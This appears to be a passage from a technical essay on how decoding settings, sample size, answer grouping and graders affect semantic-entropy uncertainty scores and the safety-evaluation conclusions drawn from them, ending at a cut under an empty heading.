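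The order of the answers can change the entropy even when the entailment model is fixed, because the usual program compares each new answer with only one member of each class. Suppose the model matches answer B with both A and C, but doesn't match A with C. If B comes first, all three answers form one class and the entropy is zero. If A comes first, C starts a second class and the entropy is 0.64 nats.

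The model used to judge entailment can also become unavailable. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5, but McCabe and colleagues had to switch to GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI was retiring GPT-3.5.

### How a grouping error can hide the small-sample bias

Splitting paraphrases raises the entropy, while a small sample lowers the estimate on average. The two errors can cancel.

Take the earlier question with five meaning classes, whose probabilities are 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. Suppose the model words the most common answer in two ways, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10, and the entailment model fails to match them. The program then finds six classes instead of five. Splitting a class adds its probability times the entropy of the split, here 0.60 × 0.45, or 0.27 nats. These are the average plug-in estimates:

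| Answers drawn | Correct grouping | Paraphrase split off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| No limit | 1.16 | 1.43 |

With ten answers, the faulty grouping gives an average estimate of 1.15 nats, almost exactly the true entropy of 1.16. Drawing 100 answers makes the estimate worse, and so does the Miller–Madow bias correction, which raises the ten-answer average to 1.30.

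The errors cancel only on some questions. If the model always gave the common answer, in the same two wordings and proportions, the true entropy would be zero and there would be no downward bias to offset the split. Ten answers would then give an average estimate of 0.39 nats. The average is only 0.27 for a question where the model actually gives a different answer one time in ten, so the grouping error would also rank the two questions in the wrong order.

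### One name, several formulas

Software adds further choices. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*, part of an open-source library of uncertainty scores, contains three:

- The weight of a class can be the sum of its answers' probabilities or its share of the sample.
- When summing probabilities, the program can count a repeated answer every time or only once.
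- The "mean" option averages −ln w over the answers, where w is the weight of each answer's class. The "direct" option adds up −w ln w.

The table applies these options to the earlier sample of ten answers, in which seven fell into the first class, two into the second and one into the third. It assumes that each meaning has only one wording and that the three classes have true probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10.

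| Class weight | Repeated answers | "Mean" | "Direct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed probabilities | Counted every time | −0.59 | −41.23 |
| Summed probabilities | Counted once | 0.91 | 3.02 |
| Share of the sample | Not applicable | 0.80 | 2.62 |

The default is the top left value, −0.59. Only 0.80 is the discrete semantic entropy defined earlier. An entropy estimated from ten answers must lie between 0 and 2.30 nats, and four of the six values fall outside that range.

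The "direct" values are too large in size because the code sums over answers rather than classes, so a class with seven answers enters seven times. The negative values arise because the default doesn't rescale the summed probabilities to add up to 1. If all n answers are identical and each has probability p, the class weight is np and the score is −ln(np). With p = 0.9, that gives −1.50 for five answers and −2.20 for ten. When each meaning has one wording, the default score is

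−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ − Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ − ln n

where qᵢ is the share of class i in the sample and pᵢ is its probability. The last term lowers the score by 0.69 each time the sample size doubles, whatever the model's uncertainty. This doesn't affect the AUROC if every question gets the same number of answers, but a threshold chosen with five answers would be wrong for ten.

Length normalisation can matter as much. Suppose two sampled answers differ in meaning, and one is a single token with probability 0.5 while the other is a ten-token sentence with probability 0.01. Using these probabilities directly gives the short answer 98% of the weight and an entropy of 0.10 nats. Farquhar and colleagues instead average the log-probability per token, which turns 0.01 into 0.63. The sentence then gets 56% of the weight, and the entropy is 0.69 nats. The LM-Polygraph estimator does not normalise for length.

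Other choices, such as how to weight the classes, make little difference. McCabe and colleagues compared weights based on each class's share of the samples with weights based on its summed probability, rescaled to add up to 1. Averaged over questions, the two sets of weights differed by at most 5.3 percentage points in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any group of classes. Raw sentence probabilities can differ by orders of magnitude, so this close agreement suggests that the program averaged them per token.

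### Which answers count as wrong?

The rule for marking answers changes the AUROC but not the entropy. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.3 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

This rule works for short answers but can fail on sentences. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and counts as wrong, because five of its six words don't appear in the reference. If the reference is that full sentence, the incorrect answer "The capital of France is Lyon" scores 0.83 and counts as right.

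Later studies mostly use a language model as the judge. Farquhar and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no verdict, while Lin and colleagues asked for a rating of consistency with the reference from 0 to 100 and accepted anything above 70. McCabe and colleagues used the same cutoff. If a question had several reference answers, they kept the highest rating, so an answer to a question with 15 references had 15 chances to pass.

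Random marking errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5. If a share a of the answers marked wrong are really right, a share b of those marked right are really wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(true AUROC − 0.5)

If 10% of the answers in each group are mislabeled, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. This 0.06 drop is larger than many published differences between methods.

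Marking errors that depend on answer length can make an uncertainty method look better than it is. ROUGE-L with short references marks many correct long answers wrong, and an unnormalised log-probability makes long answers look uncertain. The score would then appear to detect wrong answers when it was partly detecting length.

### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Anyone who runs an open model can set the temperature, truncation and grouping. Users of the main commercial models often can't set the first two. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer the "none" option. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Google has deprecated all three settings,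 starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* has the same rule for that model.

| Models | What happens to temperature and top-p |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Developers must leave them out |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Developers can use them only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Developers should leave them out, and some values cause an error |
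| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash | The service ignores them |

The rules for decoding settings change from one release to the next. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with a separate migration guide. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* includes a sample request that sets the temperature of Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0. The newer Gemini 3.6 Flash would ignore that setting, and Google plans to have future model generations return an error instead.

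Where providers state the temperature, it is usually 1. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, Amazon's cloud service accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99 but below 1 for that model. Users can also leave both unset. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* strongly recommended keeping the default temperature of 1.0. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* reported that GPT-5 nano accepted only the value 1. Google's guide doesn't give the values used by the Gemini models that ignore the setting.

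Token probabilities are harder to get as well. Developers in another OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quote an error message indicating that reasoning models don't support them, although one developer got some from GPT-5.1. Anthropic's list of baseline settings for its newest models includes no option to return them. Google Cloud has documented an option that returns the log-probability of each chosen token, and its sample code uses Gemini 2.5 Flash.

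Discrete semantic entropy still works when the user can't change a model's temperature, because it needs only repeated answers. The usual test of the method also requires grading a separate answer drawn at T = 0.1, which the user can't generate. One substitute is to grade an answer from the largest group of answers with the same meaning. The user also can't fit a temperature, mix several temperatures or search for the best one.

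A setting that the service silently ignores is worse than one it rejects. If a researcher tested Gemini 3.6 Flash at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, all the answers would come from the same distribution. The results would differ only by chance, and the researcher might conclude that the method was robust to temperature. Intermediaries can cause the same problem. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, OpenRouter accepts temperature, top-p and top-k values for Claude 5 Sonnet, but they have no effect.

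A user can check whether a service applies the temperature setting by asking for a random number between 1 and 1,000 twenty times at the lowest temperature the service accepts. If the numbers still vary widely, the setting probably has no effect.

Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before answering, is now the main setting left to users. It probably changes the distribution of answers too. According to Anthropic, the default is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Claude Fable 5.2, so a program that switches between these models without setting the effort also changes the effort.

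### Why T = 0 doesn't always give the same answer

Greedy decoding at T = 0 should give the same answer every time, but repeated answers sometimes differ. The software blog zansara explains that computers round each arithmetic step, so the order of the steps can change the last digits. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

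Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, which can change the order of operations. zansara cites an analysis by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, who found that a model's scores for one request can depend on the other requests in the batch. Even if the same batch always gives the same result, a user can't control which other requests arrive at the same time.

Rounding differences matter when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and rounding raises the score of one by 0.01. At T = 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which has almost no effect on the entropy. At T = 0, the program picks that token every time, and the rest of the answer continues from it, so the rounding can change the answer's meaning.

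A small positive entropy at T = 0 mostly shows that the model came close to a tie somewhere in the answer. It is a poor measure of uncertainty because a model split 60 to 40 between two answers will normally give the same one every time, while one split almost exactly evenly may alternate. The result can also depend on server load. Ten requests sent together may share a batch and agree, while ten spread over a day may not.

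An entropy of exactly zero can also have a technical cause. zansara recommends storing the first response and reusing it for identical requests, which suits applications that need consistent output. But an uncertainty program that uses such a cache will get the same answer ten times, however uncertain the model is. Sending the same random seed with every request can have a similar effect at higher temperatures, because it repeats the same random choices.

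Seeds don't guarantee identical output either. Google Cloud promises only a best effort to return the same answer for a fixed seed. At T = 0 a seed does nothing, since there is no random choice to control. Users who run their own models can get more consistent results by processing one request at a time or by using software whose results don't depend on the batch. zansara notes that the first option is slower and the second requires particular hardware.

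### When the model reasons before it answers

A reasoning model first samples a chain of reasoning, r, and then an answer, y, that depends on it. The probability of an answer to question q is an average over all the chains the model might have written:

P(y | q) = Σᵣ P(y | r, q) P(r | q)

The token probabilities of the final answer give only P(y | r, q), the probability of answer y given question q and one particular reasoning chain r. The chain usually already contains the conclusion, so this probability is close to 0 or 1.

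Suppose a model reasons about whether a post breaks a website's rules, then labels it. In 70% of runs, the reasoning concludes that the post breaks the rules, and in 30% that it doesn't. After either conclusion, the model gives the matching label a probability of 0.999. The entropy of the label is 0.008 nats within any one run but 0.61 nats over repeated runs, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from which chain of reasoning the model happens to write.

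*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that label probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 in models trained to detect violations of Meta's content policies, which made it hard to choose a threshold for flagging posts. Averaging the probabilities over several chains per post moved some of the extreme values towards the middle.

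The measure of benefit was the share of violations caught when 90% of flagged posts are real violations. On one task, a single chain at T = 1 raised this share by 0.03 compared with a single chain at T = 0. Averaging four or 32 chains raised it by 0.05, but averaging eight raised it by only 0.03, so much of the variation is probably noise. The best temperatures were between 0.7 and 1.0. Above 1, more outputs had errors that kept the program from reading the label.

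When the label probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, averaging them gives nearly the same result as counting how often each label appears. On such tasks, users who can't see token probabilities can therefore get nearly the same estimate by counting labels over several runs.

The position of the answer in the output also matters. Liu and colleagues asked a model to give a first decision, answer several narrower questions about the post, and then give a final decision. On another task, this format raised the share of violations caught at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59. The gain was much larger than the one from averaging chains, and it came from changing the prompt and the label used for scoring.

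Each repeated answer needs a new chain of reasoning. A program that kept the first chain and redrew only the final label would measure 0.008 nats in the example instead of 0.61. Asking again in the same conversation causes a similar problem, because the earlier answer stays in the model's context.

Length limits can distort the sample too. Reasoning counts towards the maximum output length of Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic warns that a low limit can stop a run before the model writes any answer. The runs that hit the limit have the longest reasoning, possibly because the question was hardest for the model in those cases. A program that drops these empty runs could therefore underestimate the entropy.

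The sampled answers may come from more than one model. Anthropic lets developers have another Claude model retry requests that Claude Fable 5.2 declines. If the safety filters blocked only some of the repeated requests, the sample would mix answers from two models, and the entropy would be that of the mixture.

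## When do these settings change a conclusion about safety?

A shift of a few tenths of a nat in an uncertainty estimate matters for safety only if it changes a decision or a belief about the model. Changing the settings can overturn a developer's conclusion that an alarm will catch most errors, that the model is confidently wrong, that a harmful behaviour does not occur, or that a grader has passed the model. Conclusions based on averages over many questions usually change less than conclusions about single questions.

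### Alarms set under other settings

A medical assistant might decline to answer whenever the discrete semantic entropy of ten sampled answers exceeds 1.7 nats. If the operator later cuts the sample to five answers to save money, the assistant will never decline under this rule, because the entropy of five answers is at most 1.61 nats. With ten answers, it would have declined nearly every time on a question with fifty equally likely answers.

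With a lower threshold, a smaller sample can instead cause more false alarms. In the earlier two-answer example, the rarer answer has probability 0.3 on questions the model gets wrong and 0.1 on questions it gets right. A threshold of 0.4 nats at T = 1 then gives these results:

| Answers per question | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 41% |
| 10 | 85% | 26% |
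| 20 | 96% | 32% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 12% |

With five answers, one dissenting answer gives an entropy of 0.50 and sets off the alarm. With ten, one dissenting answer gives an entropy of only 0.325, so two are needed to set it off. False alarms rise again at twenty answers because three dissenting answers are enough, which is 15% of the sample, compared with 20% at ten. An operator who doubled the sample from ten to twenty would catch more errors but also interrupt more correct answers.

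Thresholds can fail even when the settings stay the same. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested how well thresholds for 19 uncertainty scores carry over to new questions. They set each threshold to catch a target share of the wrong answers to 500 calibration questions, then measured the share it caught on 1,000 test questions. The table shows the gap between the target and measured shares, averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, for test questions from TriviaQA. Semantic entropy used five answers per question.

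| Score | Llama-3-8B, calibrated on TriviaQA | Llama, Natural Questions | Llama, maths problems | GPT-4o-mini, calibrated on TriviaQA | GPT, Natural Questions | GPT, maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Log-probability per token | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| Continuous class count | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.191 | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.165 |
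| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |

A gap of 0.19 means that a threshold meant to catch 80% of errors might catch only about 60%. The continuous class count has gaps of about this size when the calibration questions are maths problems, although it was among the best scores for ranking answers in the tests by McCabe and colleagues. A good AUROC therefore doesn't imply a reliable threshold. Semantic entropy was one of only four scores whose gap stayed below 0.10 in every test. That result used the 2023 formula, which relies on token probabilities, and the discrete version may behave differently. With five answers, the discrete version can take only seven values, so a developer often can't hit a target share exactly.

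Bakman and colleagues changed the questions but not the decoding settings, so their results don't show how much a new temperature or sample size would matter. Changing these settings could have a larger effect than changing the questions. In the two-answer example with ten answers per question, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the share of errors caught from 85% to 47%, a bigger change than any gap in the table.

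### Why a conformal guarantee depends on the settings

Conformal prediction is a family of methods for choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. One version, which aims to catch at least 90% of wrong answers, works as follows:

1. Collect 99 questions that the model answered wrongly, and compute the uncertainty score for each.
2. Set the threshold at the tenth-lowest of these scores, and flag every answer that scores at least that much.
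3. Consider a new wrong answer. If it arises in the same way as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100.
4. The new answer escapes the alarm only if its score is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of at most 10%.

This argument holds even if the score is inaccurate. A plug-in estimate from five answers can be badly biased and still support a valid guarantee, because the same bias affects both the calibration scores and the new score.

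Step 3 fails if the calibration scores and the new score come from different settings. Suppose the model has fifty equally likely answers to every question it gets wrong. With ten answers per question during calibration, the threshold will be about 2 nats. If the deployed system draws five answers, no score can exceed 1.61 nats, so the alarm catches none of the errors instead of 90%. A different temperature, truncation rule, grouping program, entropy formula or mix of questions can also break the guarantee.

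Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over questions. The alarm could catch every error about geography and miss most errors about drug doses, as long as it caught the required share of errors overall.

### Errors that look confident

Developers care whether a model's errors are confident, because an alarm based on disagreement between samples cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. Complete agreement in a small sample is weak evidence of such confidence. If a model were evenly split between two answers, five draws would all agree 6% of the time, so five identical answers don't rule out an even split at the usual 5% significance level. Ten identical answers rule out a probability below 74% for the most common answer.

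A larger sample would separate errors that a model always repeats from those that score zero only because the sample is small. Suppose a model always repeats half of its errors, and on the other half it gives a different answer 20% of the time. With five answers per question, 66% of the errors score zero. This share falls to 55% with ten answers and to 50% with thirty, where it levels off because the remaining errors are the ones the model always repeats.

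*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied confident errors on questions the models could answer. A model counted as knowing an answer if all six of its responses were correct, one from greedy decoding and five sampled at T = 0.5. The researchers then changed the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to be accurate. The models then answered 3% to 14% of the questions they had known incorrectly, depending on the model, question set and prompt.

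They used semantic entropy and two measures based on the first token's probability to decide which of these errors were confident. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Across all models and measures, 9% to 43% of the errors counted as confident. The table gives the percentages for four of the six models.

| Model | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | TriviaQA, first-token probability | Natural Questions, semantic entropy | Natural Questions, first-token probability |
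|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 | 39.6 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 22.8 | 22.4 | 31.2 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 14.9 | 27.4 | 19.7 | 30.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 20.7 | 24.8 | 24.0 | 28.7 |

Simhi and colleagues computed semantic entropy at T = 1 and report similar results at T = 0.5. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one temperature, but the second setting doesn't address false zeros, because lowering the temperature makes them more common. On the nine-to-one question with one-token answers, ten draws all agree 35% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. Sampling more answers or using a temperature above 1 would be a harder test.

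First-token probability needs no sampling, so its results are better evidence that the confident errors are real. The same questions also tended to produce confident errors under different prompts. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the overlap between prompts (shared cases divided by all cases) was 41% using first-token probability and 18% using semantic entropy. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by only 14% and 6%. The overlap was lower with semantic entropy for all six models, which is consistent with random variation between samples. A larger sample would therefore probably change which errors count as confident, but not whether such errors exist.

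The choice of safeguard depends partly on whether the model is confident in its errors. Methods that abstain when the model is uncertain did well on errors in general but much worse on confident errors. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations did only slightly worse on confident errors.

### Behaviour that did not appear

A safety test often ends with the finding that a model did not do something harmful. If the behaviour has probability p in each run, n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

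p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of n independent samples is unsafe, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the probability of an unsafe output is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for such counts. At the same confidence level, its upper limit is slightly higher because it uses 0.025 in place of 0.05.

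| Runs without the behaviour | Highest compatible rate, one-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 52% |
| 10 | 26% | 31% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.037% |

Ten clean runs are compatible with a model that misbehaves a quarter of the time. Even 10,000 clean runs of one prompt are compatible with 300 failures in a million uses.

These limits apply only to the settings used in the test. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, a model gave no harmful answers to a prompt at T = 0.7 but four at T = 1. The effect can be large for rare behaviour. Suppose a harmful answer depends on one token with two options, and the harmful option has a probability of 1% at T = 1. A hundred runs then have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. At T = 0.7 its probability falls to 0.14%, and the chance of seeing it in a hundred runs falls to 13%. With top-p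 at 0.95 it never appears, so no number of runs can reveal the risk to users who sample without truncation.

Running each prompt more times may leave the average failure rate unchanged but reveal many more prompts that can fail. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench five times each, then 150 times each in a separate test.

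| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Share of prompts clean in 5 runs that failed in the 150 | 16.0% | 3.8% |

Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the model's overall failure rate, because the errors in the estimates for individual prompts average out over thousands of prompts. Identifying which prompts are safe would take more runs of each one.

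These settings can also change how two models compare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests. They first generated one greedy answer to each request, then 10,000 answers at T = 1. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 answers at T = 1 |
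|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B. After 1,000 samples per request, the order reversed. Temperature and the number of samples change together in the table, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the reversal.

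Counts of "at least one failure" are also very sensitive to mistakes by the grader. If a grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of safe requests would appear to fail at least once in 10,000 answers. Olmo's low figure suggests that the grader did better than that, at least on Olmo's answers, where a uniform error rate could not have been much above one in 50,000. Grader mistakes are a greater concern for the AIRBench result, where the automated grader agreed with a person on only 80% of 200 answers. Wrongly flagging one safe answer in 1,000 would make 14% of safe prompts appear to fail within 150 runs. The rate must have been lower for Gemma, because only 3.8% of its clean prompts later failed.

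### Refusals that change between runs

Single runs are also unreliable for requests near the border between refusal and compliance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests, five times at each of four temperatures. A grader labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. The table shows the percentage of requests whose label changed across the five runs at each temperature.

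| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| T = 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Across all twenty runs, the label changed for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Adding runs can only raise this percentage, so results from studies with different numbers of runs aren't directly comparable. The percentage also depends on how responses are labeled. For example, counting partial help as refusal lowers the average over the four models from 24.9% to 11.4%.

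For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label of five runs 98.7% of the time at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. These figures somewhat overstate agreement because the single run is one of the five. If users sample at T = 1, testing with greedy decoding (T = 0) gives more stable verdicts but doesn't test the model as they use it.

Labels were least stable for requests where the right response is debatable. For 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright, the most common label appeared in less than 80% of the runs. This was true of none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

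### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers cannot run every prompt millions of times, so some researchers extrapolate from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that the model shows a given behaviour in response to each query, then transform it to −ln(−ln p). On this scale, the highest values in a set of queries tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They therefore fit a line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend it to forecast p for the riskiest query in a large deployment.

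Forecasts of misuse risk for 90,000 queries, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across tests of the riskiest query, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been much further off than a factor of ten. The method assumes that the test queries resemble those in deployment and that the decoding settings are the same, since changing the temperature changes the probabilities behind the forecast.

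Other methods reduce the number of samples needed for one prompt. Angell and colleagues used 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from direct sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also reports more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling, without training an additional model. Nazeri and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of harm, given the grader's labels. This limit can prove that a model is dangerous, but showing that a model is safe requires an upper limit.

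### A grader with its own temperature

When a language model acts as the grader, its decoding settings also affect the verdict. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, the open-source safety evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. A task force that began work in October 2025 has studied how to use and improve the institute's evaluation environment, according to its *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026).

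Tamba found that the software called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1. For items near the border between pass and fail, the verdict changed between identical runs, with up to about 50% disagreement over 20 runs.

Setting the temperature to 0, so that the grader could choose only the most likely token, reduced the problem but did not remove it. In tests with models from two providers, the grader's verdict still changed on one or two of seven borderline items. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support a temperature setting, so this partial remedy is unavailable for them.

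How often a whole evaluation would reach a different result depends on the rule that turns item verdicts into a decision, so it can't be worked out from seven borderline items alone. If a model must pass every item, one item that it passes only half the time is enough to make it fail the evaluation half the time. If it must pass 90% of 200 items, seven such items give the number of passes a standard deviation of only 1.3, which matters only when the model is already close to the required 180.

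Other studies of graders also found that single verdicts varied more than overall results. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) repeated its grading of medical answers on another day at temperature 0. Individual comparisons changed, but the ranking of 13 types of error stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.81. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a grader scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an answer's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, while the correlation between average scores and the intended ranking stayed near 0.88.

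Individual results can still vary between runs, which matters to the person being assessed. When *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) graded the homework of 23 students five times, GPT-4.1, which allows a temperature of 0, gave 15 of them the same total every time. GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, did so for only three, and one student's total varied by 5 points. The two models differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole difference.

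A model can appear less stable than it is because its grader is inconsistent. In Larsen's refusal study, one grader had no temperature set, so it ran at the default of 1. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers at T = 0 to each of 154 requests, but this grader labelled the answers inconsistently for nine of those requests. The grader therefore caused at least nine of the model's 81 label changes at T = 0.

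A changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake, though. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that graders at temperature 0 sometimes changed their preference between two answers, and noted that the answers may be about equally safe.

### Consistent answers can be false

Agreement between a model's answers is not independent evidence that they are correct, whatever the temperature or sample size. Variation can be just as misleading. For example, if a model is asked to name a piece of music by Beethoven and names ten real pieces equally often, its answers have an entropy of 2.30 nats even though they are all correct.

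Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue from this that most uncertainty scores for language models are only a form of clustering. The scores measure how tightly a model's answers group together, not whether the largest group is right. They add that different scores disagree about which questions are uncertain. On a set of science questions, they compared the 10% with the highest semantic entropy and the 10% with the highest continuous class count. Based on the reported overlap, the two lists shared about 24% of their questions, compared with 10% expected by chance.

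Their further claim that the usual evaluations reward self-consistency is too strong. AUROC compares the scores with graded answers, so it falls when a model's consistent answers are wrong. For example, semantic entropy has an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Testers can detect this failure by including such questions.

Defenders of these scores can reply that the scores are meant to measure what the model believes. Bakman and colleagues hold that an uncertainty method should rely on the model alone, and that checking an answer against outside documents is a different task. Simhi and colleagues cite an earlier distinction between answers that are false and answers that conflict with the model's own beliefs. On this view, a score of zero for a common misconception accurately measures a false belief. Farquhar and colleagues likewise offered semantic entropy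 as a way to detect arbitrary errors, not all errors.

This reply is fair, but it limits what we can conclude from a low score. Even as a measure of belief, the score applies only to one wording of the question under one set of decoding settings. In the *HACK* experiments, models gave the right answer to one prompt six times out of six and then, in some cases, gave a confident wrong answer to another. A low score on the second prompt would be a poor guide to what the model believes and an even less reliable guide to whether its answer is true.

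## What should a report of sampled uncertainty contain?

Researchers often publish the AUROC from the best of several settings they tried. Chen and colleagues, who argue that most uncertainty scores are a form of clustering, compare this practice to p-hacking, or running many analyses and publishing only the one that worked. They also answer an objection from engineers, who may want to adjust the settings to suit the risks of a system's task.

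Trying several temperatures and reporting only the best result can be called p-hacking, partly because luck inflates the best result. Suppose an uncertainty score has a true AUROC of 0.75 at each of ten temperatures, and a researcher tries all ten on the same 400 questions, half of which the model got wrong. Each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.024. If the ten errors were independent, the highest AUROC would average 0.787. The errors are usually correlated because the questions are the same each time, but with a correlation of 0.5 the highest would still average 0.776. Choosing the temperature on one set of questions and measuring the AUROC on another removes this inflation.

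The other fault is hiding how much a method's performance depends on the decoding settings, and testing on separate questions doesn't fix this. A method might really reach 0.80 at T = 0.7 but only 0.60 at T = 0.5. New questions at T = 0.7 would confirm the 0.80, but only results at other settings could warn a reader who planned to run the method at T = 0.5.

Chen and colleagues reply that the engineers confuse a decision threshold with the score it is applied to. Moving the threshold trades missed errors against false alarms without changing any score, while changing the temperature changes the scores themselves. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that engineers should leave the temperature alone. The table covers the earlier questions with two possible answers, where the rarer answer has probability 0.3 if the model is wrong and 0.1 if it is right. The system draws ten answers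 and flags a question if enough of them fall outside the largest group.

| Temperature | Dissenting answers needed | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 2 | 85% | 26% |
| T = 1 | 3 | 62% | 7% |
| T = 1 | 4 | 34% | 1.3% |
| T = 0.5 | 2 | 47% | 0.6% |

For a system that can interrupt its users only rarely, the rule at T = 0.5 does better than any threshold at T = 1. Temperature is therefore a legitimate design choice, provided the engineer fixes it before the final test and reports it.

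Chen and colleagues go further and say a rigorous score must stay the same across the model's reasonable operating range. This is too strict for entropy, since its true value changes with temperature. They make a better practical point that the task may require particular settings, or new questions may make the tuned settings unsuitable. A developer who runs an open model can often avoid the first problem by drawing the extra answers at a separate temperature, but users of commercial models with a fixed temperature can't.

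### The area under the stability curve

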